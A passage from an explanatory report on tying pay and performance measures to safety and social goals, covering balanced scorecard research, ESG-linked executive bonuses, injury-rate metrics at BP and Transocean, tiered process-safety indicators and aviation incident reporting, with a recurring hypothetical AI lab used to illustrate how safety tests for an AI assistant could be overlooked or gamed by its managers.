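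The wider evidence for balanced scorecards is weaker. *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003) found that firms with scorecards were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but that scorecards had almost no association with economic performance. Albertsen and Lueg (2014) later reviewed research on scorecards and pay, and concluded that the scorecard's relevance remained unproven.

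Davis and Albright's result supports using a scorecard to increase profit. It is much weaker evidence that a scorecard can protect a goal that sometimes reduces profit. If the scorecard branches had earned more by neglecting something the financial measure left out, they would still have counted as a success in the comparison.

### Measures that only one team has

Kaplan and Norton's followers encouraged each unit to choose measures that fit its own strategy, so a company's scorecards usually mix measures that all its units share with measures that only one unit uses. In 2000, Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio's *The Balanced Scorecard* tested how evaluators handle this mixture. Fifty-eight business students each played a senior executive at a clothing company and rated the managers of two divisions, one selling to teenagers and the other selling work uniforms. Each division had sixteen measures,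 half of them shared with the other division.

Lipe and Salterio varied which division did better on the shared measures and which did better on the measures designed specifically for it. Only the shared measures significantly affected the ratings that the division managers received. One likely reason is that two sales growth figures are easy to compare, while a measure that only one division uses is hard to interpret without knowing the business.

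Students rating an invented company may not behave like executives who know their staff, and later experiments have not all agreed. *Using the Balanced Scorecard* (Gagne, Hollister and Tully) found that people used both kinds of measure. But *The balanced scorecard* (Kang and Fredin, 2012) described its study as one of many to find the bias, and reported that feedback reminding evaluators to use all the measures could help overcome it.

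Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in *The Balanced Scorecard*, confirmed that evaluators normally relied more on measures shared across units. When evaluators received detailed information about a unit's strategy, however, they relied more on measures linked to that strategy than on shared ones. Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in *The balanced scorecard*, found that an independent report vouching for the quality of the measures led evaluators to make more use of those unique to one unit, as did requiring evaluators to justify their ratings to a superior.

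Safety measures are often unique to one team because different products can do different kinds of harm. The invented lab's head of product might supervise the chat assistant and a tool that writes software. Both teams have weekly users and revenue, but they have different safety tests, one for delusions in the assistant's case and one for security holes in the code the software tool writes. If she ranks the two managers by judgment, the experiments suggest she will compare them mainly on users and revenue, even if she reads both safety reports.

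The lab could add a measure that applies to every team, such as the percentage of the evaluators' findings that a team fixes before launch. This would make teams easier to compare, but a team could score 90% by fixing nine trivial faults and leaving one dangerous one. The lab would still need the specific tests to find out how dangerous each product was.

A lab could also put the specific tests into a formula, so that the head of product could not overlook them. But the formula would need a target for each test, and she would struggle to tell whether a target was too easy. She can see that 50 million users is an ambitious target because she knows how other products have grown. She has no other team's results to compare with the 1% limit on endorsed delusions, and the people best able to tell her whether it is strict enough are the evaluator and the product manager whose bonus depends on it.

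## What happened when executive pay was tied to social and environmental goals

Boards face a similar problem when they set goals for a chief executive. Directors can compare a profit target with last year's profit, but they have little to compare with a goal such as a more inclusive culture, and the person who knows most about it is often the one whose bonus depends on it. Large companies added many such goals anyway. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, that did so grew from 12% in 2004 to 63% in 2023, according to Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*

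Investors call these environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. They include targets for carbon emissions, workplace injuries and the number of women in senior jobs. Tying pay to them is the closest thing to a large trial of paying executives for something other than profit, although nobody assigned the goals to companies at random.

### How a goal becomes a payment

In an American public company, a committee of independent directors sets executives' pay, usually advised by a consultant who looks at what similar companies do. For the average S&P 500 chief executive in 2023, salary made up about 10% of target pay, the annual bonus 18%, and long-term awards, mostly in shares, 72%. Nearly all the companies with ESG goals put them in the annual bonus, where they had an average weight of 15%, so the goals affected only about 2.5% of a chief executive's target pay.

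Many committees calculate bonuses as a weighted sum. Badawi and Bartlett give the example of an executive with a target bonus of $2 million, a fifth of which depends equally on an emissions goal and a diversity goal. If she exactly meets the emissions goal and beats the diversity goal by 50%, her ESG score is 1.25, and that part of her bonus pays 1.25 × 20% × $2 million, or $500,000. Other committees base the bonus on financial results, then raise or lower it for ESG performance, for example by up to 10%.

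Some committees simply judge how the executive did. In Microsoft's 2022 financial year, the board based 10% of Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus on culture, diversity and sustainability. It decided he had greatly exceeded expectations and paid him 165% of that part, about $1.24 million. The board pointed to growth in the proportions of Asian, Hispanic and Black employees, though no group's proportion had grown by more than one percentage point. A year later it paid him 110%, partly for carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees".

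Boards may also choose goals with their shareholders in mind. American shareholders hold a regular advisory vote on executive pay, known as say on pay. Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober (2026) found in *Beyond ESG* that companies around the world tended to add new pay measures, ESG or otherwise, after many shareholders had voted against the pay plan. Companies often added ESG measures in areas where they were already strong, with negligible effect on their overall ESG results.

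### What outsiders could check

American rules require companies to explain how they set the important parts of executive pay, but they can keep a specific target secret if publishing it would help competitors. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined how much shareholders could learn from these explanations. They read the 2021 filings of 97 companies in the S&P 100, leaving out three incorporated in Ireland. The 97 companies made up more than half the value of the American stock market.

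Of these companies, 51 (52.6%) used ESG goals in their chief executive's pay for 2020. Only 14 of the 51 disclosed how much the goals counted. The weights ranged from less than 1% to 12.5% of total pay, and most were between 1.5% and 3%.

Bebchuk and Tallarita argued that an outsider judging such a goal needs a clear target, the actual result, and enough context to tell whether the target was hard to reach. Nine companies published both a target and a result for at least some of their goals. The chemical company Dow, for instance, aimed for women to make up 28.4% of its global workforce and reported 28.1%. But it did not publish the share at the start of the year, so a shareholder could not tell whether 28.4% was ambitious.

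Only Exelon, an electricity company, met all three conditions. It measured how often its customers lost power and for how long, published its targets and results for that year and the two before, and explained that its latest targets matched the top 25% of companies in its industry. Bebchuk and Tallarita pointed out that these measures were closer to ordinary operating statistics than to what most people mean by ESG.

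They had two objections to the whole practice. The first is that any list of goals covers only some of what matters to the people a company affects, so executives will neglect the rest, as Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. Many companies in the sample rewarded diversity or fewer accidents, but none rewarded its chief executive for raising employees' wages or making their jobs more secure. An executive can also meet a narrow goal without helping anyone. A company can reduce its reported emissions by selling a polluting plant to a buyer who keeps running it, or raise its average pay by outsourcing its worst-paid jobs.

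They considered their second objection more serious. Chief executives have a lot of influence over the boards that set their pay, and shareholders can limit that influence only if they can see what the company is paying for. A vague ESG goal gives a friendly board a respectable reason to pay the chief executive more. The people the goal is supposed to help, such as workers or neighbours, have no vote on it.

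Better disclosure would answer much of the second objection but not the first. Even if an AI lab published the delusion test, the target, three years of results and its competitors' scores, its managers would still have reason to neglect any danger the test did not cover.

### Easy targets or real effort

Badawi and Bartlett went on to check how often executives reached their goals. They could classify the ESG results of 247 companies and the financial results of 479, all for annual bonuses:

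| Result | ESG goals | Financial goals |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded every goal | 76% (188 of 247) | 44% (212 of 479) |
| Missed every goal | 2% (6 of 247) | 22% (107 of 479) |

Executives may have met their ESG goals because boards set easy targets or because they worked hard. If they had done unusually well, outside ratings of their companies' ESG performance should have improved. Badawi and Bartlett compared ratings from three agencies in 2021 and 2023. Among companies with ESG goals, they found no significant difference between those that met every goal and those that missed some. Shareholders also tended to cast more votes against pay plans at companies that met every ESG goal, but not at companies that met every financial goal. But the agencies often disagree, and shareholders may have been objecting to some other part of the pay plan.

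Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG goal, about half missed a goal for worker safety, usually based on the injury rate they had to report to the government. The oil company EOG Resources, for example, missed its injury goal in the same year that it beat its goals for emissions and spills. Executives seem to have failed more often where an official definition made failure hard to hide. But injuries also depend partly on luck, so companies would sometimes miss even an easy target. These misses were also concentrated in energy companies and utilities, which may set goals differently from other companies.

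In a discussion of the paper, Albuquerque (2025) suggested that executives may have more control over ESG results than over profits. For example, a chief executive can ensure that a training programme starts on time but cannot prevent a recession. The 247 companies may also be unrepresentative, because Badawi and Bartlett could not classify another 57 that tied bonuses to ESG goals but disclosed too little about them.

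The pay consultancy WTW's *ESG metrics and executive pay* (2025) found notably higher payouts for ESG goals than for financial goals only in North American annual bonuses. It also found that goals judged qualitatively tended to pay more than goals measured by numbers. Soft targets are therefore a likelier explanation for the higher North American payouts than executives' greater control over ESG results, which would probably raise ESG payouts everywhere.

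However, an earlier consultancy report, which Bebchuk and Tallarita discuss, found that executives met ESG goals slightly less often than financial ones. In preliminary results from 1,719 companies outside the S&P 500, Badawi and Bartlett found that only about 24% used ESG goals and that their executives met them less often than executives at S&P 500 companies did. Companies in financial trouble were more likely to have ESG goals but less likely to pay out on them. If boards had used the goals mainly to protect executives' pay in bad years, those companies would probably have paid out more often.

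### Companies that paid for lower emissions

The best-known favourable evidence comes from *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023), a study of 4,395 public companies in 21 countries between 2011 and 2020. The researchers compared how each company's direct carbon emissions changed in years when its executives had ESG goals and in years when they didn't. They found no significant difference for ESG goals in general, but emissions fell when the pay plan specifically included carbon emissions.

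After companies tied executive pay to ESG goals, their ESG ratings improved at two of the three agencies that the study used. Profits did not improve, and share returns were somewhat lower, especially where pay depended on emissions. Cohen and colleagues described these results as statistically weak and suggested that some shareholders may be willing to give up some return for lower emissions.

A company that has already decided to close its coal plants may add an emissions goal to its executives' pay because it knows it will meet the goal. Bebchuk and Tallarita raised this possibility about an earlier version of the study, and noted that the association held only for European companies. The study also counted only emissions from facilities that a company owned or controlled, so selling a polluting plant would have counted as a reduction. Another working paper, *CEO Compensation*, found only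 small and statistically insignificant effects of ESG-linked pay on direct emissions, and attributed this partly to goals that were minor and hard to verify.

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether companies used ESG goals to enrich executives. Companies with such goals did not pay their chief executives unusually well, and they had more independent directors on their boards. Bebchuk and Tallarita had already responded to similar findings by arguing that companies that care how shareholders see their pay decisions might use ESG goals to disguise generous pay. That is possible, but it makes their theory hard to test, because both good and bad governance would then support it.

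### Boards that also weakened financial incentives

Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *How ESG Pay Metrics Change CEO Incentives*, found that many boards that added ESG goals also weakened the rewards for competing financial work, as Holmström and Milgrom had advised. They studied pay contracts at 735 American companies from 2008 to 2023 and calculated how much an executive would gain through the contract's financial measures if the share price rose by 1%. This gain averaged about $23,500. It fell by about $4,600, or 20%, after a company introduced ESG goals, and rose again when companies removed them.

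Adding another financial measure had no such effect. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that boards were sensibly making room for a hard-to-measure task. They also found no change in executives' total pay, and took this as evidence that boards were not using ESG goals to overpay executives.

An executive is better off if total pay stays the same but less of it depends on the share price, because the income is safer. The link between pay and share price weakened most when the ESG goals were vague. Boards may have been trying to keep executives from neglecting work the boards could not measure, or executives may have negotiated an easier contract.

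The gains in ESG performance were small. *The Hidden Trade-Off in ESG Incentives* (Gómez, 2025) gives the example of an executive who would have earned about $100,000 from a 5% rise in the share price, but earns $80,000 once pay is tied to ESG goals. The company's ESG rating rises by 0.3 points, compared with an average rating of 60.

In the two-task example, cutting the hypothetical AI lab's growth reward by 20% would help only a little. It would lower the safety reward needed to get any safety work from 0.5 to 0.4, but a typical ESG goal affects only a few percent of a chief executive's pay.

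### When executives know how the score works

Badawi and Bartlett favoured standard measures because shareholders can check them more easily. But a manager who knows how a company calculates a score also knows the easiest way to raise it. *Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a board that cares about social results and a manager who understands how the ESG score works. In this model, as in the simpler case Gibbons describes, the board does best to keep the reward weak when the score is easy to game.

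In the model, a manager finds it harder to game several independent scores than one. Suppose the invented lab pays for results on a single delusion test, and the product manager knows that most of the test's conversations involve people who think their neighbours are spying on them. His team might raise the assistant's score by ten points by training it on that theme alone, without making it safer for anyone with a different delusion. If the lab instead averaged five tests written by different people, and the trick worked on only one, the average would rise by two points. If the other four tests were copies of the first, it would rise by the full ten. Chaigneau and Sahuguet found that extra scores could make gaming worse if they were of low quality or too similar to the existing ones.

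A standard measure makes it harder for a board to hide an easy target, but it can also make it easier for managers to cheat when the target is hard. Which effect matters more depends on how closely the measure tracks the real goal. An injury rate counts people who were hurt, although companies can under-report injuries. A test score for an AI assistant is based on a sample of what it might do, and the score is less informative once the team knows what is on the test.

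Chaigneau and Sahuguet also argued that a board should reward social performance separately only if the board wants more of it than the share price already encourages. If investors punished an AI lab for every unsafe launch, the lab would not need a safety bonus for executives who held a lot of shares. The bonus would matter for dangers that investors overlooked or that would mostly harm people outside the company.

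### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Many companies dropped diversity goals from executive pay after conservative activists, and then the Trump administration, pressured them to do so. Before that, the percentage of S&P 500 companies that tied pay to diversity had grown by 44% between 2021 and 2023, according to The Conference Board's *Emerging Trends in C-Suite Pay*. Kerber (2025), in *Under pressure, U.S. companies back off DEI pay metrics*, cited a count by the consultancy Farient Advisors in which the share of S&P 500 companies with diversity measures in executive pay fell from 57% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. Other counts for 2025 were higher, including one of 35% from Governance Intelligence, but they also showed a steep fall.

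Other ESG goals lasted longer. About three quarters of S&P 500 companies still had at least one in WTW's 2025 study, only slightly fewer than the year before, according to a summary by Quiver Quantitative. By spring 2026, companies were dropping environmental goals too. proxypro's *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?* counted a net loss of ten sustainability measures among 80 S&P 100 companies that had filed by late April, and no company had added one. The aerospace company RTX cut its bonus measures from six to two (adjusted net income and free cash flow). Coca-Cola reassigned the weight of its sustainability goals equally to revenue, earnings per share and free cash flow.

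Some companies renamed these goals instead of dropping them. In a sample of companies that filed in late 2025 and early 2026, 14% had removed a diversity or other ESG goal and 36% had renamed one, according to Corporate Board Member's *Security, DEI And Tariffs*. Only 6% still had a goal related to diversity. A renamed goal may reward the same work as before, but shareholders will find it harder to tell whether it does.

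Boards continued to pay executives for more than profit. IR Impact's *Executive pay metrics in S&P 500 shift away from broad ESG criteria* (2026) reports that non-financial measures made up around 30% of annual bonuses at S&P 500 companies. In energy companies and utilities, where accidents and regulators can directly affect the business, they made up more than a third of the assessment. Measures for artificial intelligence were among those that became more common in the spring 2026 filings. At Salesforce, these reward executives for getting customers to use and pay for its AI products.

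Diversity goals had been under unusually direct political attack, so a safety goal at an AI lab might last longer. But a pay committee can rewrite a bonus plan every year. If a lab adds a safety goal mainly because investors or politicians are asking for one, it can remove the goal just as easily when they stop asking, or when a competitor's growth makes them impatient. The findings of Agarwal and colleagues suggest that its executives would then regain their stronger financial incentives.

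### Where the goals seem to have worked

The most promising results came from numerical targets for specific outcomes. Emissions fell where pay depended on emissions, but not where it depended on overall ESG performance. *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation* (2026) offers a reason to expect this. An explicit goal is likely to work better than an informal understanding when an objective measure exists, as it does for greenhouse gases, but it may not work better for a goal like community involvement.

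Pressure from outside the company probably helped. Cohen and colleagues found somewhat stronger results in Europe, where disclosure rules were stricter and public concern was greater. Since these pressures could have reduced emissions on their own, the study cannot show how much the bonuses added.

Gómez advises boards to choose a small number of goals that are measurable and matter to the company's finances. When companies used two or three ESG goals, an executive's gain from a 1% rise in the share price fell by about $7,200, and with four or more it fell by about $8,400. With measurable or financially important goals, it hardly fell. He treats the weaker link between pay and share price as a drawback to minimize. A lab that wanted its executives to care less about growth might welcome it, provided they turned the freed attention to a real safety goal.

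The reliability of even a well-chosen metric depends on who defines and checks it. EOG Resources took its emissions figures largely from data it had to report to the federal environmental agency, its spill figures from reports required under state law, and its injury rate from the definition used by the workplace safety regulator. Falsifying any of them to earn a bonus would also have risked trouble with a regulator. The invented lab, by contrast, writes and runs the delusion test itself and reports the score to its own board.

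## Safety indicators in oil, nuclear power and aviation

Companies that tie executive pay to an injury rate, as EOG Resources did, usually choose some version of the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the primary measure of safety performance for nearly fifty years. Like the goals that seemed to work in ESG-linked pay, TRIR measures a specific outcome, and a regulator, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), defines which incidents count.

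The calculation is simple:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. A rate of 1 therefore means that roughly one worker in a hundred had a recordable case that year. A case is recordable if the worker dies, needs time off or lighter duties, or needs medical treatment beyond first aid. A company with three such cases in 350,000 hours has a rate of 1.71. The rate counts a cut that needs stitches the same as a death, and it leaves out near misses, including those that could have killed someone.

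### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

BP had been getting better at preventing everyday injuries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions. The US Department of Energy (2007), summarising the panel's work for its own staff, wrote that the injury data had created "a false sense of confidence".

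Safety engineers call the prevention of rare, large accidents process safety, and the prevention of everyday injuries to workers personal safety. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, compares the two in a 2012 presentation, *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators*. According to the presentation, personal safety depends on things like training and protective equipment, while process safety depends on design, maintenance and careful control of changes to the plant. It gives slips, trips and falls as typical of the events that injury rates capture. Front-line workers and supervisors do most of the work on personal safety, but process safety also needs engineers and senior executives, who control the budgets for it.

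The CSB's investigation of Texas City found that BP's management had "paid attention to, measured, and rewarded" personal safety rather than process safety, as quoted in *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019), a blog post about the agency. It also found that BP did not encourage people at the refinery to report bad news. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of process safety, except that here the rewarded and neglected tasks were both called safety.

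The regulator, OSHA, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high, a CSB investigator explained in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The agency had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the Texas City refinery, in 1998, despite the site's history of fatal accidents.

### Transocean's best year

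Five years later, on April 20, 2010, oil and gas from a BP well called Macondo reached the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and exploded. Eleven people died, and about five million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf. The rig belonged to Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, which employed nine of those killed.

Transocean's filing on executive pay for that year nevertheless described 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the company to justify this, and Transocean (2011) replied with its figures since 2000. The most recent were:

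| Year | Recordable incident rate | Employee deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.03 | 2 |
| 2006 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 2007 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2008 | 0.86 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 9 |

The injury rate fell every year, while deaths rose every year from 2007. Some of the increase in deaths might have come from having more workers, because the figures from 2008 include staff from another large driller that had merged with Transocean. But the company already had a warning that the two numbers could move in opposite directions. Transocean's *2009 Letter to the Shareholders* (2010), dated four weeks before the explosion, reported four deaths and a "best-ever" injury rate in the same sentence.

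Safety counted for a quarter of Transocean executives' 2010 bonus. Half of that depended on the injury rate and half on a measure the company had invented, the total potential severity rate. A rig manager entered each incident into a calculator that scored how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 point for first aid to 30 for a death. The company reviewed these scores, added them up and divided by hours worked, and a lower result meant a larger bonus.

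Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended annual report, gives the weights and results. The last column shows what each measure added to the bonus, in percentage points of the target:

| Measure | Weight | Payout on that measure | Added to bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable incident rate | 12.5% | 95.2% by formula, cut to 0% | 0 |
| Potential severity rate | 12.5% | 134.8% | 16.9 |
| Cash flow | 50% | 0% | 0 |
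| Cost of new rigs | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| New business software | 15% | about 186% | 27.9 |
| Total | 100% | | 44.8 |

The formula would have paid 115% of target for safety. Steven Newman, the chief executive, recommended paying nothing for the injury rate because of the deaths, and the board's pay committee agreed. That reduced the overall safety payout to 67.4% of target. The company did so badly on cash flow and new rigs that safety provided more than a third of the bonus in the year of the explosion.

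The severity rate was meant to correct the main weakness of the injury rate by giving more weight to dangerous events. Deepwater Horizon accumulated 383 points in 2010, and its severity rate of 677.7 was by far the worst in the fleet. But Transocean averaged it with about 130 other rigs, which worked more than 40 million hours in total, and the fleet's rate was 35.35, better than the target of 38. Without Deepwater Horizon, the rate would have been about 33.5, and the payout on this measure would have been about 159% instead of 135%. The disaster's effect on the severity rate therefore reduced the executives' bonuses by about three percentage points of their target bonus.

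Transocean's severity measure counted a death as only ten times as bad as an injury that needed medical treatment. It covered only the company's own employees, so the deaths of two contractors added no points, and neither did the oil spill or the loss of the rig themselves. The claim that 2010 was the best year was also weaker than it looked, because Transocean had tracked severity only since 2007, and its published rates for 2007 and 2008 were lower than the rate for 2010. Transocean explained that it had changed its method in 2009 and that the new method would have raised the 2008 figure from 34.0 to about 43.5, but it did not give a recalculated figure for 2007.

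Newman's safety bonus was $139,378, down from the $239,232 that the formula produced. His whole bonus was $374,062 (ENR, *Executives of Firm in Gulf Oil Spill Get ‘Safety’ Bonuses*, 2011). After the filing became news, Transocean conceded that its wording "may have been insensitive" (Barr, *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, 2011). Within days, Newman and four other executives promised their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. Fortune's *Transocean's safety bonus buffoonery* (2011) put the gift at more than $250,000, out of total bonuses of $898,282. The SEC kept asking for a fuller explanation until November, when the company filed the amended report.

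Transocean's plan had something like a gate, because a death "may override" the safety measure. The committee paid nothing for safety in 2008, when two employees died, and cancelled the executives' entire bonus in 2009, when four died. In 2010 it cancelled half of the safety part, and the executives still received two thirds of their target for safety. Transocean explained that the 2009 deaths had come close together in four different regions, and that its figures had improved across the fleet in 2010. The committee used its discretion only to lower the safety award, which is the safest way to use it. But an override that depends on directors' judgment can evidently weaken just when a disaster has eliminated the executives' other bonuses.

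### What the companies were not counting

On the day of the explosion, senior visitors from BP and Transocean were aboard Deepwater Horizon to celebrate seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. CSB found that BP's performance contracts for staff contained almost nothing about process safety, apart from targets for introducing a new management system. One of Transocean's main indicators was the number of cards workers filled in each day after watching colleagues work. Transocean's 2004 assessment of major hazards produced 27 recommendations. Twenty-three concerned matters like warning signs, protective equipment and storage lockers, and none addressed the risk of a major accident.

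Two earlier incidents gave better warning of the Deepwater Horizon explosion than the injury rate did. Drillers call an unplanned flow of oil or gas into a well a kick, and a crew that notices one late may lose control of the well. The Deepwater Horizon crew was slow to respond to a kick on March 8, six weeks before the explosion. BP investigated it only as a geological problem, to save drilling time. A few months earlier, a slow response on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, had let drilling mud and hydrocarbons reach the rig floor. The rig's equipment sealed the well and nobody died. Transocean wrote an advisory about the incident, but the Deepwater Horizon crew never received it. An injury rate doesn't count events in which nobody is hurt, even if they nearly caused a disaster.

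The companies also made risky changes without reviewing them. BP altered its plan for closing the well at least five times in a week without a formal risk assessment. The crew pumped in cement left over from an earlier well. The cement contained an additive that could have spoiled the new mixture, but nobody had assessed the substitution. CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) found that both companies had written policies for reviewing such changes, and that these policies met or exceeded the industry's voluntary guidance. Checking only that the policies existed would have missed these failures. A useful indicator would have been the share of changes that were reviewed, much like the share of the invented lab's new versions that go through the evaluator's test.

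Government awards encouraged the same complacency. The offshore regulator gave BP nine safety awards between 1989 and 2009, mainly for personal safety, and BP was a finalist for another when the well blew out.

### What a year without a disaster can show

Disasters are so rare that a year without one is only weak evidence that a company is safe. This limits the value of paying for disaster-free years, even though they are the outcome the company cares about.

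Suppose a company has 20 rigs, and rigs like these average one disaster per 100 rig-years. The company should expect 0.2 disasters a year. If disasters happen independently, the probability of a year with none is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If managers neglect maintenance until the risk doubles, the expected number rises to 0.4, but the probability of a year with none is still 67%. A year without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the rigs are well maintained. A director who began the year thinking the two situations equally likely should end it thinking there is a 55% chance that the rigs are in the safer condition.

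This company would have to operate for 15 years, or about 300 rig-years, without a disaster before a risk of one in 100 became hard to believe. At that level of risk, a run that long without a disaster would happen only 5% of the time. Few executives stay in one job that long. A bonus that they lose only after a disaster would still pay out in two years out of three at the badly maintained company.

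Minor injuries happen much more often than disasters, but a company's injury rate can still vary widely by chance. Hallowell and colleagues tested this with fifteen years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They treated each hour of work as having a small, equal chance of a recordable case, and calculated how much the rate would vary by luck if safety stayed the same. A company with one case in 200,000 hours reports a rate of 1, but its true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. A company with seven cases in 980,000 hours reports 1.4, with a range of 0.69 to 2.95. A larger company with 24 cases in six million hours reports 0.8, but its range of 0.54 to 1.19 overlaps the second company's, and chance could explain the difference.

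The same method gives a range of roughly 0.63 to 0.87 for Transocean's 2010 rate of 0.74. Both the previous year's 0.77 and the target of 0.73 are well within that range. Even with 40 million hours of work, the company could not have known whether its injury rate had really improved that year, yet its bonuses depended on the rate to the second decimal place.

In the construction data, 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, and a company needed at least 100 months of records before its past rate reasonably predicted its future rate. Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between injury rates and deaths. They took this as evidence against an old assumption in safety work that minor and fatal injuries have the same causes and occur in fixed proportions.

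That last finding is less certain than the others. Deaths are rare enough that a modest association could easily fail to show up in ten companies' records, and construction may differ from other industries. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, an article in a trade magazine, cites mining research by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which found, in a very large dataset, that traditional injury counts could predict later deaths. A regulator may therefore be able to learn something about an entire industry from the rate. But the rate is still far too noisy to decide one manager's bonus for one year, and the mining research covers workplace deaths in general, including falls and vehicle accidents as well as explosions.

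Many companies still use the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). In *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), a podcast from the American Society of Safety Professionals, Elif Erkal of the Construction Safety Research Alliance urged companies to look beyond it. She recommended checking whether workers have effective protection from hazards with enough energy to kill them. An inspector can check this without waiting for an accident.

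### Injuries that nobody records

A company can count an injury only if someone reports it. A worker with a sore back decides whether to mention it, and a supervisor or nurse may then decide whether the treatment went beyond first aid. If a whole crew will lose a bonus over one recordable case, the worker also has to consider his colleagues. SHP's article warns that under-reporting and misclassification make injury rates unreliable, and advises against using them for managers' bonuses.

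The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 report. More than a third said they had been pressured to give workers insufficient treatment to hide or play down an injury. In a 2012 report, the office estimated that about a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programmes, most of which rewarded low injury rates. Experts told the office that such programmes could discourage injury reporting, but it found little research that tested whether they did.

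The evidence that people hide injuries is therefore stronger than the evidence that bonuses make them do it. A company still has good reason to worry, because if workers stop reporting small failures, managers lose the information they need to prevent large ones.

### Counting weakened barriers

After Texas City, the CSB called for a national standard for process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, published one in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout. Recommended Practice 754 sorts events at refineries and chemical plants into four tiers:

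| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with serious consequences | A leak that causes a death or a large fire |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak or fire |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Pressure rises until a relief valve opens |
| 4 | How well people maintain those systems | Inspections past their due date |

The tiered design addresses the problem of rare events. A refinery may go years without a Tier 1 event but might have 50 Tier 3 events in a year. If the underlying rate stayed the same, the yearly count would usually fall between about 36 and 64, so a doubling to 100 would be a clear warning. Managers can also use Tiers 3 and 4 to identify what to repair, which they can't do with an injury rate.

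The standard defines Tiers 1 and 2 the same way for all companies, so they can publish comparable rates. It leaves the details of Tiers 3 and 4 mostly to each company, because a useful count depends on the equipment at the site. As a result, outsiders can compare companies best on the events that happen least often. In 2012 the CSB called the standard "a positive step forward" but criticised its focus on infrequent, lagging indicators and pointed out that it did not cover offshore drilling.

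Offshore figures show why that focus is a problem. Across the Gulf of Mexico, companies reported between six and eight losses of well control a year from 2007 to 2009, four in 2010 and two in 2011. The fall may not reflect safer drilling, because the government halted deepwater drilling for part of 2010 and numbers this small would vary a good deal anyway.

No one has shown that tiered indicators prevent disasters. Most of the evidence is companies' own counts from before and after they adopted the standard, while they were changing many other things. Managers can also game the lower tiers, for instance by postponing an inspection's due date so that it is no longer overdue. There is still a clear reason to expect the standard to work better than an injury rate. Engineers know how a corroded pipe or a stuck valve leads to an explosion, so a count of neglected pipes and valves measures part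 of the cause.

### Reports that pilots can afford to make

Aviation has relied less on rewarding low incident counts and more on making it safe to report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people aboard died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

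The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to failures of this kind. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

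NASA warns users of its Aviation Safety Reporting System database that the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. More reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report problems. The number of reports would therefore make a poor KPI. An airline that paid managers for fewer reports would soon receive fewer and learn less about its own risks.

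Airline travel has become far safer since the 1970s, but engines, collision warnings and pilot training have also improved, and nobody can say how much of the gain came from confidential reports. Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, then counted more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come close near that airport. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The leading indicator existed, but it had no threshold at which someone had to close the helicopter route.

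### Nuclear operators who grade one another

American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They had realised that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

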